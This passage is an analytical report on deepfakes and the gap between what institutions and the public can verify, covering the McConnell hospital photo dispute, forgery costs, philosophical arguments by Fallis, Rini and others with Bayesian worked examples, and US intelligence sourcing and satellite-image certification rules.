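# Synthetic media and the gap between what states and publics can verify

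## Recordings, forgeries and the question of who can check them

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with generative AI, software that produces new material on request. Many are harmless and openly labelled. A deepfake is the deceptive kind, which shows a real person or event falsely and passes for a genuine recording. Deepfakes matter to politics because most people never witness the events they judge, so they have to decide whether to believe a photograph or a clip. Governments and news organisations face the same decision, but they have much better equipment for checking.

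Mitch McConnell, the 84-year-old Republican senator from Kentucky, went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and had barely appeared in public when, on 7 July, an X account posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. It spread quickly on X and Reddit. The fact-checking site Snopes identified it as AI-made the next day, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the image through OpenAI's detection tool, which found an invisible watermark, a signal that some generators hide in their output. He also listed flaws that anyone could see, such as tubes that connected to nothing and skin that looked like plastic.

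Google's SynthID watermark exposed the forgery. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* dates OpenAI's adoption of the watermark to May 2026. The signal survived screenshots and reposting, but it exists only where a generator's maker chooses to embed it. If the forger had used OpenAI's tools in April, or a generator from a company that doesn't use SynthID, fact-checkers would have had to rely on visual clues in the tubes and the skin.

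On 12 July McConnell's office published its own photograph of the senator, propped on pillows beside his wife, Elaine Chao, with that day's *Washington Post* sports section. Fortune (2026) reported the accompanying statement, which described a fall, a brief loss of consciousness, mild pneumonia and a move to a rehabilitation facility. People immediately questioned the photograph, including the conservative activist Laura Loomer. Some users thought parts of it were AI-generated. Others claimed it was from a hospital stay in 2023, and X's chatbot, Grok, generated a reply that also gave that date.

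In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, McCullough (2026) took the photo to two specialists. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed the pixels with a technique from his laboratory. Hany Farid, who co-founded a company that makes deepfake detectors, had his team examine the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found any sign of AI. Checking tools from OpenAI and Google detected neither company's watermarks.

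All of that is weaker than it sounds. A search may find no trace of AI because the photograph is genuine or because the method missed the traces of a forgery. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, report that some forensic tools found nothing, others returned a low probability of AI, and none could prove the picture genuine. The newspaper was better evidence, since nobody could have held that page before 12 July, but it helps only a viewer who already accepts that nobody added it later. One doubter responded with a sharp "close-up" of the page, full of garbled text. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, showed that AI had invented the close-up and that enlarging the real file only makes the blurry letters bigger. Stamm advised anyone still unsure to look for other photographs of the scene, but there were none, and the senator's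 office was the only source.

### Authentication and verification

People who call the office's photograph AI-made are disputing its authentication: where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Those who say it dates from 2023 may accept that it is a real photograph but dispute its verification, which is whether it shows what people say it shows. Stamm's pixel analysis can help assess whether the photograph was AI-made, but not when it was taken. He told PolitiFact that there is no ironclad way to date a photograph once it has been shared online, because sending it can change the data in the file that would carry the date.

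The distinction follows Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which came out of a workshop of journalists and researchers. In practice, success at one task does not carry over to the other. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a clear case when it tested chatbots on a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified the fire as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT matched it to a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. A reader who posted the clip with either answer would be sharing an authentic recording with a false caption, which even a good deepfake detector would not flag.

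Authentication relies on provenance, the record of a file's origin, handling and changes. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Lavista Ferres, Poursabzi and colleagues, analyses the main technical ways to supply provenance or substitute for it: cryptographically signed records, hidden watermarks, and fingerprints that a checker compares with those of known files. All three require someone to sign the file, mark it or store its fingerprint beforehand, and a checker who gets an unmarked picture from a social network days later is too late to do so.

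A provenance channel is any means of tracing a recording to its origin. It may be technical, like a signed file or the checker's own sensor, or simply a known source who answers the phone. The McConnell case depended on the non-technical kind. People attributed a third image that circulated over the weekend of 18 July, a hospital photograph with apparent AI glitches, to the senator's staff. Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*, found no such picture on the office's website or accounts. A representative told him, "If it's not on our website, then no, I cannot confirm."

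McConnell's office could quickly settle questions about the photograph because its staff knew what they had released. A reporter could call the office, but someone reading about the photograph on X could do neither. The epistemic gap is the difference between what institutions with provenance channels can establish about a recording and what the public can. In the McConnell case, the best channel was the office itself, so people who suspected it of hiding the senator's condition had to take its word for the photograph that was meant to reassure them.

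### What a forgery costs

A convincing fake now costs very little to make. On Google's price list in August 2026, a still image cost roughly 3 to 15 cents, depending on the model and resolution. Video cost about 10 cents a second, or $3 for half a minute, and generated speech cost about 3 cents a minute. OpenAI's image prices are similar. *GPT Image 2 Pricing*, published by Segmind, a company that resells access to other firms' models, lists 1 to 15 cents a picture in April 2026 and a wait of about 100 seconds. In September OpenAI released a successor with the same charge per unit of output, and its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* describes the new model as the company's fastest for high-quality everyday images. Video takes a little longer. Segmind's *7 Affordable AI Video Generators to Replace Veo 3 in 2026* gives a wait of just under three minutes for a clip from Sora 2, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

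Synthetic video has improved since the days of silent, wobbling faces. Seedance 2.0, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, produces clips with several camera shots, background sound and lip-synced dialogue in multiple languages. It costs 24 to 30 cents a second, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The same account says that users who reach the model through CapCut, ByteDance's editing app, cannot upload pictures of real faces. ByteDance also sells the model by several other routes, and the account describes this safeguard only for CapCut.

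More expensive video generators do not reliably produce better results. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0, which costs $4.20 for a minute of video, ranked first at its launch in a contest where people compared clips without knowing which model had made them. The contest ranks generators against one another and does not measure how often viewers mistake a clip for real footage. For audio, CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* cites a figure from the security firm Doppel that fewer than one person in ten can recognise a deepfake, though a security firm has an interest in a low number.

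Many tools for making synthetic media are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and leave the user anonymous, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Examining the office's photograph took two laboratories and a day of a reporter's time, while a fake of similar quality can now be made in a couple of minutes for a few cents. McCullough interviewed one professor by phone and another by email, searched the web for earlier copies, and went through agency photographs from 2023. Stamm and a doctoral student ran their laboratory's method on the file, and Farid's team ran its own. The results appeared a day after the photograph, and on the central point the examiners could say only that they had found no evidence against it.

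### Three kinds of checker

Intelligence agencies often take pictures with their own satellites and drones. Staff can then trace a file from the instrument to the analyst, and a forger would have to get into the agency's systems to tamper with it. Analysts have less of an advantage over the public when a clip comes from social media, but they may still be able to compare it with what the agency's sensors recorded at the same place and time.

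Beyond its photographers' cameras, a newsroom depends on trained people and their contacts. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the Princeton workshop, gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Authenticating the image did not show whose missile it was, so reporters at *The New York Times* consulted experts on where the fragment came from. Such work needs specialists, databases and time, and mostly only the largest and best-funded organisations can pay for it. Contacts are also becoming less reliable, because a voice on the phone can now be synthetic, and so can the website of the institution that a source claims to speak for.

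People encounter far more claims in their feeds and search results than they could ever check, so they rely on quick signals such as search ranking, popularity and a professional-looking page. Schellmann and colleagues point out that generative AI and bots can easily fake the last two. Detection software has been slower to reach the public than professionals. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, describes a stage at which Google offered a dedicated SynthID dashboard to early testers and fact-checking journalists, while everyone else had to ask Gemini, its chatbot. Gemini proved a poor substitute when The Intercept (2026) used it to check an altered photograph showing an arrested activist in tears, which the White House had posted in January 2026. Gemini first reported markers of Google's own AI in the image, then later called it authentic.

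Public access to detection tools has improved. Since 7 October 2026 anyone can upload an image or video to a public SynthID site (Novak 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*), although it recognises only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had wrongly marked five pictures shared by politicians as AI-made or AI-edited. The people who posted them said they were neither, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Citizens now have something like a professional tool, but no expert colleague who knows when to distrust it.

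### The question of accountability

Accountability is the duty of power-holders to explain their conduct to those who can judge and sanction it. Somebody outside their control has to be able to test the explanation, and if it fails, voters at an election, a legislature or a court has to be able to penalize them.

Recordings can determine whether an attempt to hold a government to account gets past the government's explanation. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports that President Trump at first suggested the missile might have been another country's, since the Tomahawk is "very generic", and that Iran released video as evidence that it was American. The US armed forces know what they launched, but an American voter had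 to weigh the president's suggestion against a hostile government's video, with no means of tracing that video to its origin. Until somebody independent could say whose missile it was, there was nothing definite to punish anyone for.

It is unclear whether easy forgery widens the gap between what institutions and the public can verify, and whether a wider gap weakens the public's hold on government. Forgery may well widen the gap, because it makes the stray clips the public depends on less credible and leaves an agency's own sensors as reliable as before. The danger may also be exaggerated, since people have long trusted or distrusted a recording according to who showed it to them, and Schellmann and colleagues themselves trace the shift of checking onto audiences to the social media of the early 2000s. The gap may instead come from secrecy and have little to do with technology, since the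 public can't check footage that a government withholds, whether or not anyone can forge a video. AI tools may even be narrowing the gap by letting anyone with a browser run checks that only specialists could run a few years ago.

Some of these answers are compatible. Secrecy in particular could make forgery worse. A government that withholds its own footage can more easily limit the damage from a leaked clip if it can plausibly call the clip fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

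## How cheap forgery changes what a recording proves

People who can't trace where a recording came from have little to go on except the recording itself, so the size of the gap between what states and publics can verify depends on how much a recording alone can prove. In 2020, two philosophers published accounts of how forgery affects this. Don Fallis of Northeastern University asked what a viewer can learn from a video once convincing fakes are easy to make. Regina Rini of York University in Toronto asked what people will dare to say once they can dismiss any recording as fake.

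### Fallis on false positives

The coral snake is venomous and has bright bands. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same bands, so predators leave them alone too. Where no king snakes live, the bands are an excellent sign of venom. Every king snake that moves in makes the bands a less reliable sign, although the coral snakes have not changed.

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis compares a deepfake to a harmless king snake with bands like those of a venomous snake, using a theory of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. As Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022), how much an observer learns from the bands depends on how likely a venomous snake is to have them compared with a harmless one. A deepfake is likewise a false positive, a video of an event that did not happen. The more likely false positives become, the less a viewer learns from any video, including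 the genuine ones.

A film studio could always have faked a politician's speech, but few people had the money or the patience. That expense is part of why people trust video more than a sketch or a spoken statement, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). In Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, the philosopher Don Fallis describes viewers who believe a fake and others who turn sceptical because fakes are so common. He also thinks that someone can form a true belief from a genuine video without gaining knowledge, because the method was too unreliable. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock is lucky in a similar way.

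Harris concludes that the damage to video as evidence depends on the propensity of convincing fakes to appear. The number of fakes in circulation can't fully explain it. Suppose a genuine video shows a politician using a slur, and it appears just as the politician's opponents were about to fake one. No fake exists, yet anyone who believes the real video came very close to believing a false one. The mere ability to make fakes can't explain the damage either, since people have long been able to doctor photographs and others still learn things from them. The propensity depends on the forger's motive as well as the cost, so it is higher for a video of a politician using a slur than for one of the same politician uttering a platitude, which hardly anyone would bother to fake. It also depends on the audience, just as a snake expert can tell apart species that a novice can't. Most people seem to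 be novices with video. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling real videos from fakes.

Some philosophers think a belief needs more than a high chance of being true to count as knowledge. On their view, the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however long the odds, because it could so easily have won. Duncan Pritchard judges a belief by how easily it could have been false, and *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that he cannot rescue knowledge from video by pointing out that sophisticated deepfakes are rare. If that is right, forgery undermines knowledge from video even while forgeries are rare. But a voter deciding whether to believe a clip still needs some idea of how likely it is to be true, whether or not the belief would count as knowledge.

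### Rini's epistemic backstop

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) starts from the rules that make testimony reasonable to rely on, which are that speakers should mean what they say and know what they are talking about. People who keep breaking these rules get a reputation for being dishonest or incompetent. Rini argues that recordings have helped to enforce the rules for about 150 years, and she calls this role the epistemic backstop.

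Sometimes a recording settles a dispute. Rini calls this acute correction. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. He resigned within weeks of having to hand over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only heard it through his own body. The public was not convinced, and he resigned.

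Rini thinks the quieter effect, passive regulation, matters more. People describe public events more carefully when they know that someone may have filmed the events. After firing FBI director James Comey in 2017, President Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared. In Rini's view, the threat ended up helping Comey because it reminded everyone that he'd had good reason to tell the truth.

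She fears a run of "backstop crises", public disputes that a recording should settle but doesn't. She imagines a politician who says something offensive in a video interview, and whose staff then insist that an actor gave the interview using real-time face-swapping software. Experts argue for days about lip movements and blinking, and people side with whomever they already liked. This does harm even if nobody falls for a fake. After a few such episodes, any speaker whom a recording contradicts can call it a deepfake, and might even be right, so speakers have less reason to be careful about what they say.

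This argument rests on the idea that a recording depends less on its maker's word than other evidence does. In a Berlin gallery, Rini once saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had been to the temple, and the painting looked wrong to her. A photograph showed that Klenze had painted the view from an angle that does not exist. She could trust the photograph over the painting because she did not have to rely on the photographer's taste or honesty in the way she had to rely on Klenze's. If video loses that independence, she argues, it becomes only as good as its maker's reputation, and nobody can use it to check what people say because it is just another person's word.

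### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, puts numbers on what Fallis describes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds someone assigns before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they assign afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

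The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A rumour spreads that soldiers fired on a crowd, and a viewer gives it a 20% chance of being true. If the soldiers fired, there is a 60% chance that someone filmed it and posted the clip. If they did not, there is a 0.6% chance that someone forged a clip. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 0.6, or 100, so the appearance of a clip raises the viewer's odds from 0.25 to 25, which is a 96% chance that the soldiers fired.

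If forgery becomes cheap enough that a forged clip appears in 20% of the cases where nothing happened, the likelihood ratio drops to 3 and the odds reach only 0.75, a 43% chance that the shooting happened. A clip that would once have nearly settled the matter now leaves the viewer thinking that the shooting probably did not happen. This also weakens Rini's passive regulation. An officer who plans to deny a real shooting is still 60% likely to face a clip, but he can now call it fake in front of people who already think it probably is.

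Viewers also end up further apart. Suppose a government supporter initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the event in the clip happened, and a critic thinks there is a 50% chance. When forgery was rare, the clip would have raised those estimates to 84% and 99%, so both would have believed it happened. With cheap forgery, they rise only to 14% and 75%. Rini expected opinion to split along partisan lines, and here it does even though both viewers reason correctly and neither has been deceived.

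An institution that can check the clip has a second piece of evidence. If its check passes 90% of genuine clips and 5% of forgeries, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it multiplies the odds by 18 after the clip itself has already raised them. After a pass, the institution's confidence is 99.8% when forgery is rare and 93% when it is cheap, compared with 96% and 43% for the public. The gap grows from about 4 points to 50 even though the check is no more accurate. When forgery is rare, the clip alone brings everyone close to certainty, so the check can add little.

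Those figures are for a clip that passes. When forgery is cheap, a clip that fails takes the institution down to 7%, while the public stays at 43%. The average gap, weighted by how often clips pass and fail, grows from 6 points to 42.

The result depends on the check staying as good as it was, but a check that looks for traces of AI in the pixels may get worse. If it came to pass 45% of forgeries, the institution would reach only 60% confidence, and the gap would shrink to 17 points. In this model, cheap forgery widens the gap for institutions with a provenance channel, which better image generators do not weaken. If an institution's only advantage is better software, the gap may not widen for long.

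### What a report can repair

The institution can tell people what it found, but how much that helps depends on whether they believe it. Suppose people think the institution is honest with probability *t*. An honest institution announces "passed" only when the clip passed, while a dishonest one announces "passed" whatever the result.

If the public puts the chance that the result is reported honestly, *t*, at 0.9, people expect to hear "passed" for 91% of genuine clips (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 for the dishonest case) and 14.5% of forgeries (0.9 × 0.05, plus 0.1). The likelihood ratio is about 6.3, so hearing "passed" raises the public's belief that the clip is genuine from 43% to 82%. With *t* at 0.5, the two rates are 95% and 52.5%, the ratio is 1.8, and belief rises only to 58%.

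| Evidence, starting from a 20% prior | Forgery rare | Forgery cheap |
|---|---|---|
| The clip alone | 96% | 43% |
| The clip, and "passed" from an institution with *t* = 0.5 | 98% | 58% |
| The clip, and "passed" from an institution with *t* = 0.9 | 99% | 82% |
| The clip, and a pass on one's own check | 99.8% | 93% |

How much of the gap a report can close therefore depends on how much the public trusts the institution. It closes about four-fifths at *t* = 0.9 and less than a third at *t* = 0.5. Trust hardly mattered when forgery was rare, because even a viewer who thought the institution as likely to lie as not would end up 98% confident. When forgery is cheap, even viewers who trust the institution completely reach only 93%, which is less than the clip alone used to give them.

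A better check does not make up for missing trust. If the institution bought a perfect check that passed every genuine clip and no forgeries, the half-trusting public would move from 58% to 60%. These people worry that the institution is lying, which better forensic equipment cannot prevent. Senator McConnell's office was an extreme case, since the doubters expected it to call its photograph genuine whether or not it was.

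A single value of *t* is a simplification, because someone might trust a defence ministry completely about a foreign army's videos but hardly at all about a clip of its own soldiers. The gap may therefore be hardest to close when the institution has something to hide.

### Were recordings ever independent?

Joshua Habgood-Coote disputes Rini's starting point in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), arguing that people have always relied on others to learn from recordings. He compares recordings to instruments. A person who reads a thermometer trusts nobody in particular but depends on the people who designed and maintain it, and on the standards they follow. In the same way, a viewer depends on the habits and rules of those who shoot, edit and publish recordings. Habgood-Coote cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes's observation that newspaper photographs stayed credible after digital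 editing arrived because photojournalists treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

A good deal of history also supports him. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, after the fall of the Paris Commune, Eugène Appert sold montages of the revolutionaries' supposed crimes, made by pasting their heads onto photographs of actors and adding dates and names. In 1898, film-makers staged naval engagements of the Spanish-American War with toy boats, and the editor of a photography magazine summed up the trade as "Everybody 'fakes'". Things improved without new detection technology, when news photographers began to stake their professional standing on accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult.

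Habgood-Coote's argument amounts to rejecting the example's starting false-positive rate of 0.6%. Cameras never guaranteed so low a rate, and where it was low, people's conduct kept it low. The cause of a false positive makes no difference to the formula, so an old clip with a new caption weakens a recording as evidence just as a deepfake does. If the starting rate is 5%, the viewer begins with 75% confidence instead of 96%. The institution's pass raises that to 98%, so the gap was already 23 points before AI, and it still grows to 50. His history makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it, and he accepts that deceptive deepfakes make video a less reliable source. He calls the loss that Fallis describes merely quantitative. Fallis can agree, since he claims only a quantitative loss, and a fall from 75% to 43% is a large one.

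The objection is more serious for Rini. If recordings always depended on trust, they were never quite the independent check she describes. Habgood-Coote even suggests that people's testimony may be enough to check other people's testimony, in which case it would not be a disaster if video became testimony too.

Rini discusses photographs faked long before AI, including the work of Stalin's retouchers and the cardboard fairies that fooled Arthur Conan Doyle. She argues that trust in photographs did not collapse because people could check them against video. When a 2019 picture seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, for example, a journalist went looking for the video. If people can no longer trust video, they will have no similar kind of recording to check it against.

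She also points to how quickly people can now make fakes to order. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and pointed out that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. This corroboration, or support from an independent source, was convincing because nobody could have forged both videos in the time available. Someone who can forge one clip for a few cents can also forge a matching one from another angle. A second clip multiplies the odds again only if its origin is independent, and an ordinary viewer cannot establish that.

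Habgood-Coote's doubts about the technology are out of date. He described a 2022 fake of President Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck, and he pointed out that convincing deepfakes took skilled impersonators and large sets of pictures. Making one now takes a couple of minutes. His proposed remedy, a social norm against passing off deepfakes as real, has a better record, but it worked in newspapers on people who had jobs and reputations to lose, and people posting anonymously on X risk neither. Rini also worries that even if people could learn to live without recordings as a backstop, as everyone did before the nineteenth century, it would take time because nobody alive has had any practice.

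### Will forgers hold back?

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) replies to Fallis with more examples of animal signalling. It grants that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues that the threat could still be negligible, because signalling systems have safeguards against cheats. Nestlings mostly beg honestly, since they and their parents both want them to survive. A funnel-web spider signals its weight by shaking the web and can hardly seem heavier than it is. Rhesus monkeys harass group members that find food and keep quiet about it. Cheats also need the signal to keep working. If predators stopped avoiding banded snakes, the harmless ones would gain nothing from their bands.

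This denies that the rate of forgery would climb to 20% and stay there, since forgers who overdid it would destroy the trust they rely on. That may hold for forgers who want to be believed, but Rini also describes authoritarians who flood the public with conflicting videos so that people stop trusting anything, and they lose nothing if trust in recordings collapses. The cost of forging a recording was also one of the safeguards, and it has largely gone. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* itself acknowledges that some of the mechanisms may be losing their effect.

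Bees can sensibly keep visiting flowers even if most of them are fakes without pollen, as long as a wasted visit does little harm and missing a real flower does a lot. People may likewise be right to keep watching clips that they only half believe. It is much less clear that someone deciding whether an army has shot civilians should tolerate as much error.

### Trusting the source

Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, an essay for the magazine *Psyche*, advises viewers to judge footage by who stands behind it, and he thinks the backing of a reputable news organisation is enough. He argues that nothing within a video has ever guaranteed its accuracy, because people could always slow footage down, hire a lookalike or misdescribe the scene. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise doubts that technical quality is what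 makes visual misinformation believable.

He rejects the assumption that one rate of forgery applies to every clip. If a careful broadcaster would show a false clip of the shooting in only 0.6% of the cases where nothing happened, its viewers can still be 96% confident that it happened, however many forgeries are on X. The fall to 43% then applies only to clips from unknown accounts. This limits the damage, and Fallis accepts that the source matters, since in his interview he too tells viewers to ask who it is.

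Harris acknowledges that people can withhold trust or misplace it, and that others can exploit it. Some people thought the Apollo 11 broadcast was fake even though it came from widely trusted sources. His 96% therefore applies only to viewers whose *t* for the broadcaster is close to 1. Habgood-Coote notes that, from Rini's point of view, anyone who replies by having viewers rank sources by reliability has conceded her main claim, that a recording is now no better evidence than the word of whoever supplies it.

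The concession does the most harm to people without a reputation. Rini observes that smartphone videos of police brutality gave Black Americans a way to confront a public that had not believed them. A bystander with such a video could once convince strangers without anyone's endorsement. Under Harris's rule, the same clip is weak evidence until someone with a reputation vouches for it. If it shows soldiers firing on a crowd, the army may be the institution best able to check it.

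## How states check recordings and how they are deceived

The army in the last example can check the clip of its soldiers because it knows where they were. A foreign intelligence agency may also be able to check it using its own evidence, such as drone footage, recordings of the soldiers' radio traffic, or information from an officer it pays in the unit. Agencies keep most of this work secret, but the United States publishes many of the rules its analysts must follow. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, issues these rules.

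### From the drone to the decision-maker

Suppose a US agency holds drone footage of the square as well as the bystander's clip, which an analyst found on Telegram. The footage comes from a government aircraft with the time and position attached, and it stays on government systems that log who handles it. An analyst who relies on it in a finished report adds a numbered endnote. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive usually called ICD 206, sets out what the note contains, including who produced the material, the date, the classification, and an identifier exact enough for a reader with access to find the file. The note should cite the most original usable version, so that readers reach the footage and not a colleague's summary of it.

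The Telegram clip has a much shorter trail. The analyst can name the account that posted it, but often not the person who filmed it. Since the post may disappear, the agency has to keep its own record for at least a year.

Another standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial material. ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024, and Federal News Network reports that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to a Pangea Research guide that quotes the standard, an analyst who uses a clip from a company that collects and resells social media posts must cite the owner or creator of the original, where it appears online, and any changes the company made, such as adding a location.

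If a recording can be traced only as far as an anonymous account, the paperwork can only show that. This still helps a decision-maker, who learns that nobody has found the recording's origin, whereas someone who sees the same clip on X gets no such note. ICS 206-01 also calls on agencies to share as little "unevaluated" open-source data as they can. This is sensible, because a clip shared under an agency's name looks as if someone there has checked it.

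Analysts must also cite their software. The 2017 version did not mention AI, but an analyst who now uses a program to count the soldiers in the clip, or a chatbot to summarise posts about it, must document the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its output. The same model can give a different answer if the prompt or settings change. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies' open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026 had already warned of "inaccuracies and hallucinations" in generative AI.

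The analyst must then describe the quality of each source. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, lists factors such as the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and "possible denial and deception", which would include forgery. Analysts must also use all available relevant information and assess plausible alternatives, so a report on the shooting should consider whether somebody staged or generated the clip. The drone footage, the radio traffic and a satellite picture of the square are very useful here because they reach the agency by separate routes, and a forger who had corrupted one would still have to corrupt the others. ICD 206 strongly encourages analysts to state which sources corroborate or contradict one another, but does not require it.

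When the analysts reach a judgment, ICD 203 gives them a fixed vocabulary for how likely it is to be true.

| Wording in a US intelligence report | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
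| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

In this vocabulary, a member of the public in the last section's cheap-forgery example would say the shooting was "unlikely" to have happened, and the institution that checked the clip would say it was "very likely" to have happened.

Confidence is a separate grade, usually high, moderate or low, for how solid the basis of the judgment is. An analyst might write that the soldiers very likely fired, then add in another sentence that confidence is moderate because only one source had a view of the square. The directive forbids putting both grades in one sentence. A National Intelligence University (2024) paper, finished in 2019 but released by ODNI five years later, found that agencies agreed on the three levels but used different criteria to assign them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Only some also considered the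 potential for deception, so the risk of forgery could lower a report's confidence grade at one agency but not at another. The paper also noted an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate".

The report then goes to a general, a minister or the president. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. In an urgent case they can send the report without its full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That exception is reasonable, but a forged clip is also most useful to its maker in a crisis, before anyone has had time to trace it.

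When an agency intends a report for public release, ICD 206 requires it to remove the sourcing information first. An outsider who reads that soldiers very likely fired on a crowd can't tell whether that judgment rests on video from the government's own drone or from Telegram. Outsiders have only the agency's word, and those who only half trust the agency will give it little weight.

It is hard to say how well the system works. ICD 203 requires regular reviews of finished reports, with findings for Congress and the agencies, but does not require ODNI to publish them. One critic of the probability scale, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, wrote in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, that only a "tiny percentage" had used the ICD 203 framework, though this is one person's recollection. The rules set out what analysts are supposed to do, so outsiders cannot tell from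 them how often a forgery gets through.

### Certifying satellite pictures

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, is the best public example of an agency certifying pictures before anyone uses them. In Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’*, from about 2020, NGA's chief information officer, Mark Andress, described "significant vetting" before the agency accepts an image. An engineering team certifies the accuracy of each product and its metadata, the attached record of details such as time and place, and also checks material from foreign partners. NGA was working with the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites and buys commercial satellite images, to develop algorithms for screening images.

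Metadata helps expose forged satellite images because a satellite can photograph a place only when its orbit takes it past. A forger has to match the satellite's position as well as the shadows and the weather. Getting the image directly from the satellite's operator leaves fewer opportunities to tamper with it. Screening algorithms give weaker protection because better image generators may learn to evade them.

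NGA's more recent public statements focus more on its own use of AI than on forgery. *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era* (Chapman, Tewkesbury et al., 2024) cites NGA as acknowledging that people had used AI to alter satellite images maliciously, though not yet widely. In June 2025 Breaking Defense described a new template that tells readers when a product is entirely machine-made. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, wanted commanders and the president to know when no human had worked on what they were reading. An NGA spokesperson would not release the template or the full text of the disclosures.

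In *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026), the deputy director told Congress in March that more than 400,000 users had access to one NGA service for commercial imagery, which delivered over 325 million unclassified images in 2025. He said automated tools did about 30% of basic analytic work. He discussed interference with GPS signals but did not mention forged images. No workforce could inspect hundreds of millions of images one at a time, so certification has to depend heavily on software and on the companies' own custody of their files. In May, the new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, announced a forthcoming framework for becoming "an AI first organization" and an office to bring in commercial technology faster (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

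Outsiders see satellite pictures without this vetting. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the state-aligned *Tehran Times* posted before-and-after images that seemed to show a devastated American base in Qatar. The picture was AI-generated, as Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. The US military could compare it with its own satellite images and ask people at the base. Everyone else needed commercial satellite images, which governments can restrict.

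Such pictures became even easier to make later in the year. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, reports that Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth at the end of July. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear weapons, used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. The federation's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* argues that such images are unlikely to start a war or influence targeting on their own, but could quickly cause panic and sway public opinion. If that is right, fake satellite pictures harm the public much more than they harm a large state with its own satellites.

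### Human sources as a check on fakes

Large states still depend on much material that they did not record themselves, including intercepted calls, which an adversary can also fake. The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published an article on this problem in March 2026 by Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014. The article gives Mulligan's own views on what agencies should do and makes few claims about what they are doing.

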